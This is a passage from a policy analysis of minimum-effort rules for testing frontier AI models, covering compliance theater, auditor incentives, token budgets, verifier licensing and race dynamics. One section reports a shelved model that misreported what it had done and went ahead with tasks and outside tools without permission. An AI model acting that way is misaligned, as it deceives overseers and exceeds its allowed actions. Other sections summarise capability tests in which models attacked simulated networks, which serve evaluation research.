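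However, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some companies below the exemption's $75 million threshold seemed to stay small on purpose, investing less and paying more cash to their shareholders. AI developers that hope to grow a hundredfold are less likely to limit their growth to save $10 million, but a legislator can easily weaken the incentive to stay small by phasing the minimum in. A developer that passed $500 million in revenue could start with a third of the required testing effort and reach the full amount at $1.5 billion, when a $10 million bill would be 0.7% of its revenue.

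## Does a minimum turn testing into box-ticking?

A minimum encourages box-ticking if a developer can meet it without learning much about its model. Rules that count only days or tokens have this weakness. A rule that requires testers to match likely misusers is less prone to it but harder to enforce. Two field experiments on pollution control in India suggest that the number of checks matters less than who chooses and pays the people doing them, and whether anyone repeats their work.

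### The charge of "compliance theater"

In *New York's RAISE Act*, the lawyer John Eden warns that the law's testing requirements may lead to "compliance theater". He predicts that developers will document their procedures and keep records but learn little about catastrophes from the tests. In his view, disasters that kill a hundred people or cost a billion dollars arise when millions of people use a model in unpredictable ways, which no sandbox can reproduce.

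This objection applies to testing in general, and a longer testing period would not resolve it. But a capability test can be useful without reproducing a catastrophe. If a model breaks into a simulated corporate network, its developer knows that it may need stronger safeguards, even though nobody can say how much damage a real attack would do. Eden's objection is more convincing for harms that depend on how many users interact with a model, because these harms may not show up in any capability test.

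A minimum effort requirement can also make testing less meaningful in ways that Eden does not discuss. Developers might stop at the minimum, do more of whatever the rule counts, follow an outdated rule, or spend their testers' time on paperwork.

### Stopping at the minimum

A minimum can reduce testing only if some developers already do more than it requires and the rule leads them to cut back. Suppose three developers test their models for 10, 20 and 40 days, an average of about 23, and the law then requires 28. If the third developer keeps testing for 40 days, the average rises to 32. If it cuts back to 28, the average still rises to 28, but its model gets 12 fewer days of testing. That could be worse overall if its model is the most dangerous of the three.

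A minimum seems to put little external evaluation time at risk, because as of January 2026 no developer was known to give outsiders more than 28 days. Too little is public to say how many developers test internally for longer than 28 days.

A required minimum might lead a developer to test less by removing its uncertainty about how much is enough. A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may do extra tests to be safe, but it might drop them if its lawyers can point to a number and say it has done enough. A number can also change how people think about a duty. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six, and they stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service.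 A testing team could similarly start asking whether it has done its 20 days instead of whether it has looked hard enough, though parents paying a few dollars are a distant comparison.

Evidence from American paper mills suggests otherwise. Shimshack and Ward found in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008) that many mills discharged less pollution than their permits allowed, and even these mills cut their discharges further when regulators enforced the rules more strictly. One explanation is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill needs a safety margin to stay within its limit.

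A developer knows exactly when it has met a 20-day minimum, so it has no need to do extra testing to be sure of complying. If it must instead match the effort of likely misusers, it has a reason to do extra, because it cannot be sure where a regulator will draw the line. The risk that developers will do only the minimum therefore comes mainly from fixed quantities. Legislators can reduce this risk by stating that a developer may have to do more than the minimum. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), written by the independent experts who chaired the Code's drafting, took this approach to the Code as a whole. Under the draft, following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

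### Doing more of what the rule counts

A rule can also change what testers work on. Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a worker divides effort between several tasks and an employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that one may be worse than no reward. This can happen in capability testing only if the counted and uncounted work compete for the same staff or money, and the counted work is a poor indicator of what the tests find.

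Suppose a team has the budget for 400 attempts at a hacking task with its existing tools, and the model succeeds in 0.1% of them. It could instead spend half the budget on better tools that raise the success rate to 2%, and make 200 attempts.

- Existing tools: 1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%
- Better tools: 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

With better tools, the team is three times as likely to see at least one success. But if the law required 400 attempts and the budget stayed the same, the team would have to choose the worse test. The problem disappears if the law also counts engineering work toward the minimum, or if the team has enough money for both the better tools and the 400 attempts.

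Developers can easily do a large amount of testing with standard question sets. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. The benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions into the Code's categories, after checking its output against the judgement of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

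| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

More than half of the questions concerned the tendency to make things up, usually because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as making something up. The language model sorted the questions imperfectly, but even if it missed nine out of ten questions about hacking, the true number would be only about 310, or 0.16% of the total.

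If each question took 1,000 tokens, a developer would use about 195 million tokens to run all six benchmarks. That is almost as much as UK AISI allowed for two attempts at its simulated attack on a corporate network. A rule that counted only tokens would treat the two exercises as equal, although just 48 of the benchmark questions concern hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

The study does not show that developers test so badly in practice. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods would also rule out relying on these six benchmarks. The study is a reason to be wary of a simpler rule that counted questions, tokens or hours and let developers choose the tests.

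The Code's drafters seem to have seen this danger. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures, often numerical, of how well an organisation meets its commitments. The chairs sharpened the reporting duties instead and told companies not to expect KPIs in the final version. They gave no specific reason, but their drafting principles include making measures hard to circumvent, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". The principles also include balancing specific commitments with the flexibility to update them quickly, and the chairs said they wanted a simpler text. The final Code kept one number for testing time, but only as an example.

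### Following an outdated rule

John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI is "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and he considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. A disclosure rule does go out of date more slowly than a prescriptive one, because developers describe whatever methods they currently use, but it also lets them keep using poor methods.

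Bailey's argument succeeds against a minimum only if the required quantity becomes outdated faster than officials can change it. How quickly that happens depends on what the rule counts. Suppose a rule sets a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, and the budget testers need doubles every six months. After two years, they need 160 million tokens, and the rule requires only a sixteenth of that. The six-month figure is an assumption, but longer tasks need far more tokens, so a token minimum would probably become outdated quickly as models improved.

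A minimum set in days goes out of date more slowly, because faster computers and better software let testers do more each day. But it could become too short if each attempt takes much longer. Twenty-eight calendar days contain 672 hours, enough for six 100-hour attempts in a row but only one 400-hour attempt. In that case, testers could still run many copies of the model at once, but they would have no time to learn from the first round and try again.

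The closest precedent is a dispute over which models a law should cover. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's SB 1047 said that a fixed compute threshold might eventually apply to routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous capabilities. The governor vetoed the bill, so their prediction was never tested.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the rules for developers' frameworks at least once a year. But any change would have to go through the normal federal process of publishing a proposal and considering public comments, so a token minimum could be well out of date before a new one took effect. The Code's drafters preferred to refer to sources that other people keep current, such as incident databases, technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. This avoids frequent amendments, but someone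 still has to maintain those sources.

### Spending testers' time on paperwork

Few people can test a frontier model well, and Hatheway (2026) says in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can do it work for the companies that build the models. If a law makes these researchers write reports, they have less time for testing. How much testing time they lose depends on how much of the writing other staff can do.

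Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with the original RAISE Act was 2,810 hours in the first year. A team of ten testers who each work 2,000 hours a year would lose 14% of its time if it did all this work itself. If lawyers and technical writers did nine-tenths of it, the team would lose 1.4%.

The problem can become severe, as it has in medicine. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) reports that 57 American doctors, observed at work, spent 27% of their day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and other desk work. Some of that desk work helps patients, and AI developers can delegate more of their paperwork than doctors can. There seems to be no comparable study of AI testers.

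Most of the paperwork would come from disclosure and audit rules. Under the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, one of the largest developers would owe at least 11 documents in a year with three major releases: four quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, two replies to its verifier, two reports to the Under Secretary and a public report on each release. An effort minimum by itself would add little paperwork beyond a record of the work done, which a careful team keeps anyway. So it makes little sense to oppose a minimum because of paperwork while supporting the disclosure rules that would create most of it.

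### Two experiments in Gujarat

The best evidence on counting checks comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran two large experiments with the state's pollution regulator. One changed auditors' incentives, and the other increased the number of inspections.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants that had to commission a regular environmental audit. Normally, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

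Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined measure.

Both groups had to commission the same audits, so a rule that counted audits would have rated them equally, even though one group's reports were far more truthful. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

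This result is a warning about external evaluation under the Code, because the developer finds its own evaluators, and those who want to be hired again may hesitate to report bad news. The Commission can partly remedy this by repeating a developer's tests. It could choose some of them at random, as the Indian engineers did, instead of waiting for a reason to be suspicious. But repeating an elicitation exercise is much harder than measuring the smoke from a chimney, and two honest teams may get different results from the same model.

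*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment by the same researchers at 960 plants. The regulator had rules on how often to inspect each plant, but did not always follow them. Its staff normally decided which plants to visit, but the experiment raised inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants to at least the prescribed minimum, which roughly doubled the inspection rate.

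The additional inspections improved compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections did, and the regulator generally reserved its harshest penalties for such plants. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

Raising the required number did little here because much of the extra effort was misdirected. A law requiring 20 days of testing for every risk could similarly make testers waste time on risks that a particular model hardly poses. Testers should be free to concentrate on the abilities that worry them most.

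But the inspectors in Gujarat worked for a regulator that wanted to find the worst polluters, whereas a developer may gain from finding nothing. The experiment therefore supports giving discretion to a regulator or independent evaluator more than to the developer. An outside evaluator that the developer chooses and pays falls in between.

### Three ways to write the rule

A legislator who wants more elicitation can require a specific amount, set a standard for the outcome, or make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A hacking task that costs $10 an attempt shows how these options differ.

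| Form of rule | Example | What an inspector checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | At least 100 attempts at each task | The number of attempts | Ages quickly and ignores skill |
| Outcome standard | Get as much from the model as a relevant misuser could | Whether the testers' methods were as good as the misuser's | People disagree about what misusers can do |
| Duty to defend assumptions | State who the misuser is, what that person can spend and why the tests match this | Whether the assumptions are plausible and the tests fit them | The developer can choose convenient assumptions |

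Requiring developers to defend their assumptions makes an inspector's work easier than an outcome standard does, without fixing the amount of testing in advance. Suppose a developer assumes a misuser has $1,000 to spend, enough for a hundred attempts at $10 each, but makes only ten attempts itself. Even an inspector who knows little about hacking can see that the test doesn't match the assumption. If the developer assumes a budget of only $100, ten attempts match, and the inspector has to argue that real criminals would spend more.

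The regulator could prevent this by publishing its own profiles of misusers, with their budgets, skills and tools, and updating them every year. Developers would then have to match a profile they did not write. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) makes a similar proposal for deciding which models the government reviews. Officials would publish the threshold and keep the tests secret, as American export controls have done with encryption. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them.

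Reported effort is only one way to judge how thorough testing was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits, from a review of limited length to continuous verification that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The level reflects what an audit could have found, though assigning it also takes expert judgement.

Vague standards are harder to enforce. In the budget for testing a major release, a developer that made ten attempts at each week-long task instead of a hundred would save $1.44 million. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing, and the fine is $5 million. If the regulator can prove a breach of a fixed quantity 95% of the time, the expected fine is about $2.4 million, which is more than the developer saves. If it can prove a breach of an outcome standard only 40% of the time, the expected fine is $1 million, which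 is less than the developer saves.

- Fixed quantity: 0.5 × 0.95 × $5 million ≈ $2.4 million
- Outcome standard: 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $1 million

The expected fine exceeds the saving under the fixed quantity but not under the standard. Deterring the same shortcut under the standard would take a fine of more than $7.2 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a vague rule needs heavier fines or better inspectors. Eden reports that the RAISE Act limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. In this example, a developer certain to pay that fine would still save money by taking the shortcut.

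Vagueness also worries critics who want less government power. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, describes the federal government's handling of new models in 2026 as licensing in practice, in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the industry's agreements with the White House contain no thresholds for when a company has failed to comply. Ball and the Cato Institute both fear that officials will decide case by case, and a published number would limit their discretion.

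Critics therefore ask for opposite things. Bailey thinks detailed rules cannot keep up with AI, while Ball wants to know what the requirements are. Eden raises both problems in the same document. He expects documented testing to be done for show, and he dislikes the discretion that flexible standards give regulators. His alternative, a list of prohibited applications, would be clearer, but it would not tell a developer how hard to look for dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model.

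A sensible compromise is to combine a low fixed minimum with a duty to match published profiles of misusers. The minimum would make it easy to punish a token effort, such as ten attempts in one afternoon. The duty to match the profiles would give developers a reason to keep testing after they reached the minimum.

### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the detail to the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with changes in frontier model development. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

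The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an independent verification organisation's (IVO's) licence after finding that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying that a developer has controlled catastrophic risk. A verifier that kept running last year's tests could therefore lose its licence without any change in the law. This directly addresses the problem of rules becoming outdated, but it covers only the verifier's methods, not the developer's own elicitation.

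Other grounds for revoking a verifier's licence discourage box-ticking. A verifier would lose its licence if it failed to follow its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if models it had verified did not meet the bill's standard. In the second case, it could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out. But the standard is vague. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

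The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects verifiers to compete on speed, competence and price. It expects the threat of losing their licence to keep them rigorous. The auditors in Gujarat also competed for customers, and most of the plants that broke the particulate limit were still reported as compliant. Under the U.S. House bill, developers would choose their own verifiers, which risks the same result.

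The bill contains some protection. Its conflict-of-interest rules would require verifiers to disclose where their money comes from, and the Under Secretary could order new assessments to reproduce earlier findings. These assessments would resemble the engineers' repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order them regularly or at random.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) comes closer to the Indian experiment. In the final phase of its proposal, the government would assign an accredited verifier for each type of risk, although developers would also choose some verifiers. According to amuse, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews of the most advanced models because he thinks third-party audits alone are not enough.

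Each of these options depends on people who are hard to find. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says an independent private market for this work does not exist yet. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls CAISI, the government's own testing body, understaffed and under-resourced. The FRONTIER Act would let panels of outside experts advise the Under Secretary on when to revoke a licence, which would help officials judge whether a method was obsolete. But if only three organisations had licences, revoking one could remove a third of the country's capacity for these assessments, and officials might tolerate outdated methods to avoid that.

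## What does too little testing cost, and who bears it?

More effort in testing often reveals abilities that a short test misses, especially in hacking, so there is good evidence that tests can be too weak. Developers also differ widely in how much effort they promise. The harm from weak testing is much harder to measure. It can only be estimated, because as of early November 2026 there were no reports of an AI disaster on the scale that the American laws and bills describe. Most of the harm from a missed ability would fall on people who have no say in the release.

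### Better set-ups for the same models

In 2024 two teams took published hacking tests on which models had done badly and improved the conditions under which the models worked.

In one of the tests, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a model was shown the source code of a small program and had to give an input that would crash or exploit it. The model had to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, built a system called Project Naptime that let models reason at length, run scripts, use a debugger and check their answers automatically. The table gives the models' scores, out of 1, on exercises with buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error.

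| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo did far better in one attempt with good tools than in 20 attempts without them. The same tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because weaker models struggle to use several tools in a row without a mistake. A tester who had tried the tools only on the older model would have concluded that they weren't worth using. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

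On a second set of exercises, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime, but Meta had unintentionally left an easy way to crash many of the programs, which accounted for some of the gain. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the model scored 0.12 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. They also thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to security researchers' daily work, so even a perfect score on one test did not mean the model was dangerous.

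The other team, from the non-profit Palisade Research, worked on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. Google DeepMind had reported a score of 29% with Gemini 1.0, and another group had reached 72% with specially designed tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, the Palisade team (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reached 95% after a few weeks of work, using well-known prompting methods, ordinary hacking software and five attempts per task.

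Palisade used newer models than DeepMind did, so the jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of the set-up. But GPT-4o's own score rose from 30% with the basic set-up to 50% with ten attempts, and to 83% with better prompting and tools. The models may also have seen some answers in training. When the team told the agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine of the 85 right. Even if it had memorised all nine, it would still have solved at least 72 tasks, or 85%.

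### Token budgets since late 2025

For a long time, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of the task or could not recover from mistakes. UK AISI and Irregular found, however, that models released in November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

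AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to other fields. It expresses some results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time.

| Test | Budgets in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million → 50 million | Horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Short hacking tasks, the frontier in 2026 | 2.5 million → 50 million | Horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
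| Simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | Below 30 million → 30 million or more | No model finishes below 30 million |
| Software engineering | 1 million → 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| Medical questions | Usual budget → larger budgets | No further improvement |

The token budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI earlier estimated, it would have doubled every 2.9 months at the larger one. A developer that relied on tests with small token budgets would underestimate its current model's capabilities and overestimate the time before a later model might become dangerous.

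The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is extrapolated from tasks that take a human at most 12 hours. AISI reports that two of the strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget could reveal little else about these models on the same tasks. Their testers needed harder tasks, and a rule that required only a larger budget would have wasted their money.

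McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models using the same set-up and found that newer models usually gained more from large token budgets. They allowed up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where published tests typically allow 64,000. They deliberately used simple methods, so someone determined to misuse the models could probably get more out of them. In the hacking tests, however, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and people misusing models in other fields may be unable to check this.

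How testers use the extra tokens also matters. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them kept improving. The study rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats an eleventh ten times out of eleven. At the largest budgets, every system gained less than that from working longer. Testers would then do better to start new attempts than to extend old ones, provided they can recognise the best result.

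There is also evidence against steady gains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that making attempts longer eventually stopped helping. Repeated attempts helped less than they could have, because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answers. The study left out methods that compress a model's record of its earlier work, one of which AISI used in its long runs. This could explain part of the disagreement, though the two groups also used different tasks. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its work, for example by running code.

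Higher scores can also mislead. UK AISI warns that testers overestimate a model if they refine their methods on the same tasks they use for the final test, and it uses separate tasks for each. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests need active defenders, since success against a passive target is weaker evidence about a real attack. But RAND also saw a model use progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. A test that always starts with an untouched system would miss this. An effort minimum should therefore leave testers time to make their tests more realistic as well as longer.

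### Do developers already do enough?

If every developer already tested as hard as likely misusers would, a minimum would add costs without revealing anything new. The December 2025 ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest that some developers come close to this standard in their written safety frameworks and others do not. The raters, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether a company's framework gives good reason to believe that the company's elicitation matches what threat actors could do.

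OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Five of the 12 companies scored zero. A minimum based on likely misusers would therefore add little to what OpenAI's framework already describes, but it would require a lot from the lowest-scoring companies. Some of those are probably too small to be covered by a law aimed at the largest developers. Cohere, for example, scored zero on every criterion about testing for dangerous capabilities.

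The same ratings show weaknesses that a single good test would not fix. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how often they would test, and seven scored that low on how they account for later improvements such as fine-tuning and better tools. Ten scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the company, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. No company scored more than 25% on letting outsiders review or contribute to its test methods.

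SaferAI rated written commitments, and a company's actual testing may be better or worse. The raters also gave more weight to whether a commitment existed than to how good it was. Companies have since had a year to revise their frameworks.

Information on actual practice is less complete. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that developers rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place, although some customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta reported in only one sentence that it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors in Llama 3.1. OpenAI did better, publishing results for o1 both with and without safeguards.

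Testing a model only with its safeguards on can miss capabilities that a misuser would find after getting round the safeguards. These examples are from 2024, and companies may well have improved, especially those that have since signed the Code, which calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators still get only short periods for testing, which is more recent evidence that testing effort falls short.

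Even well-resourced testers do not reach the limit of what a model can do. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempted attack on its simulated networks, and the model was still improving when the tokens ran out. It failed to complete the attack on one network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attacks on both of AISI's networks. Because the model had changed, this does not prove that more effort would have been enough the first time, but it does show how quickly a negative result can go out of date.

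### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows

Better test results prevent harm only if developers act on them, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

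OpenAI confirmed the decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

Defenders of a required minimum can point out that OpenAI gave up a flagship launch, just before its annual developer conference, because of test results. Critics can answer that OpenAI ran the tests and acted on them without any required minimum, so a responsible developer does not need one.

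Neither side should rely too heavily on the GPT-6.1 Astra case, because the tests the model failed measured how it tends to behave, while a minimum for elicitation mainly concerns the most a model can do. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected defenders is a closer parallel.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because paying customers would soon complain about a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. A hidden ability to break into hospital networks would not bother most customers, and the hospitals could not complain until after an attack. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a danger that threatens only people who are not its customers.

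Cases of too little testing are also less likely to become public than cancelled launches. A developer that finds a problem and cancels a launch usually has to explain why, while one that tests too little, finds nothing and releases the model has nothing to announce and may not know that it missed something.

### Who pays for a missed ability

Defenders reply that a developer gains the revenue from an early release but pays for only part of the harm from a dangerous ability that its tests missed. This externality can change how many weeks of testing make sense. Suppose that after its usual tests, a developer still has a 10% chance of having missed a dangerous ability, and that each additional week of testing halves this chance. A missed ability has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, an expected harm of $200 million. An additional week costs $0.8 million, about a quarter of the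 budget for a month of testing, and does not delay the release. The developer bears 10% of any harm.

| Additional week | Harm prevented | Developer's share of that harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | $0.25 million |
| 4 | $1.25 million | $0.13 million |
| 5 | $0.63 million | $0.06 million |

When everyone's losses are counted, the first four weeks of testing are worth their cost, but the fifth is not. The developer stops after one week if it counts only its own losses. The three weeks it skips would have cost $2.4 million and prevented $8.75 million of expected harm. The developer would need to bear at least 64% of the harm to have a financial reason to do the fourth week.

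All the inputs are invented, and the example assumes that the developer prevents the disaster whenever it finds the ability. But the gap between one week and four weeks exists entirely because the developer does not bear nine-tenths of the harm.

Some of the benefits of an early release also go to people other than the developer. Users often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and defenders may use it to repair software that other people depend on. A developer that considers only its revenue therefore has too little incentive both to release early and to test. Which of these problems matters more depends on the model and on how much delay the tests cause. When testing runs alongside other work, as in the example, it doesn't delay the release, so only the weak incentive to test matters.

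### Races between developers

Competition can reduce testing even when a disaster would hurt the developers as much as anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's s is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

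A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, the losing teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The rival then gets a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays when

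s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Safety is lower when the lead is small or enmity is strong.

Suppose s = 1 stands for 28 days of tests and the leader is 7 days ahead, so Δ = 0.25. With e = 1, the leader can run only 7 days of tests, and with e = 0.5 it can run 14.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not include a legal minimum in their model, but one is easy to add. If the law requires both teams to test for at least 14 days, the rival can no longer gain time by testing less than that. Even with e = 1, the leader can then test for 21 days and still finish first. With the minimum in place, the leader in this example tests longer than the law requires, because it no longer has to fear a rival that does almost no testing. This supports premise R5 of the defenders' reply and partly answers the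 worry that developers will stop at the minimum.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, the average gap between the best two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for disclosure rules, because rivals can see from published test results how close they are. But publishing how long each team tested might reassure the others that nobody is skimping on testing, an effect the model doesn't include.

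The numbers above rest on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that all safety work causes delay. Real developers overtake one another every few weeks, earn money in second place and can do much of their testing while they work on other things. These differences weaken the pressure to cut safety work, so the numbers do not describe the current industry.

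Some developers' rules suggest that the pressure exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under the Anthropic framework that SaferAI rated, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every developer reasoned this way, all of them would end up with weaker safeguards.

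In September 2026 the heads of both companies called for the whole industry to slow development. Their calls fit the model fairly well, because a developer that would lose by slowing down alone may gain if everyone has to slow down. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, made during the same competition, shows that developers do not always give in to the pressure.

### The record of harm so far

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By early November 2026 there were no reports of AI models contributing to harm on that scale, although AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Critics can fairly ask why the damage has been so limited if testing is so inadequate.

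An ability that testing misses does harm only if someone discovers it and wants to misuse it, the developer's safeguards fail, and the victims' own defences fail too. Each step may be unlikely, but RAND reports that the skill an attacker needs is falling quickly because coding agents can now write and run attack scripts on request.

The record is also short. The models that make good use of large budgets in hacking tests date from November 2025, so there is only about a year of experience with them. The table shows how much a quiet year can rule out. The middle column uses the figures from the example of additional weeks, treating the 20% chance of a disaster as the product of a 40% chance that somebody tries to use the ability and a 50% chance that all the defences fail. The other columns halve or double each probability. All three assume 20 major releases a year.

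| | All halved | Example | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests miss a dangerous ability | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Somebody tries to use it | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| All the defences fail | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of a $1 billion disaster per release | 0.25% | 2% | 16% |
| Expected harm per release | $2.5 million | $20 million | $160 million |
| Chance of a year without a disaster | 95% | 67% | 3% |

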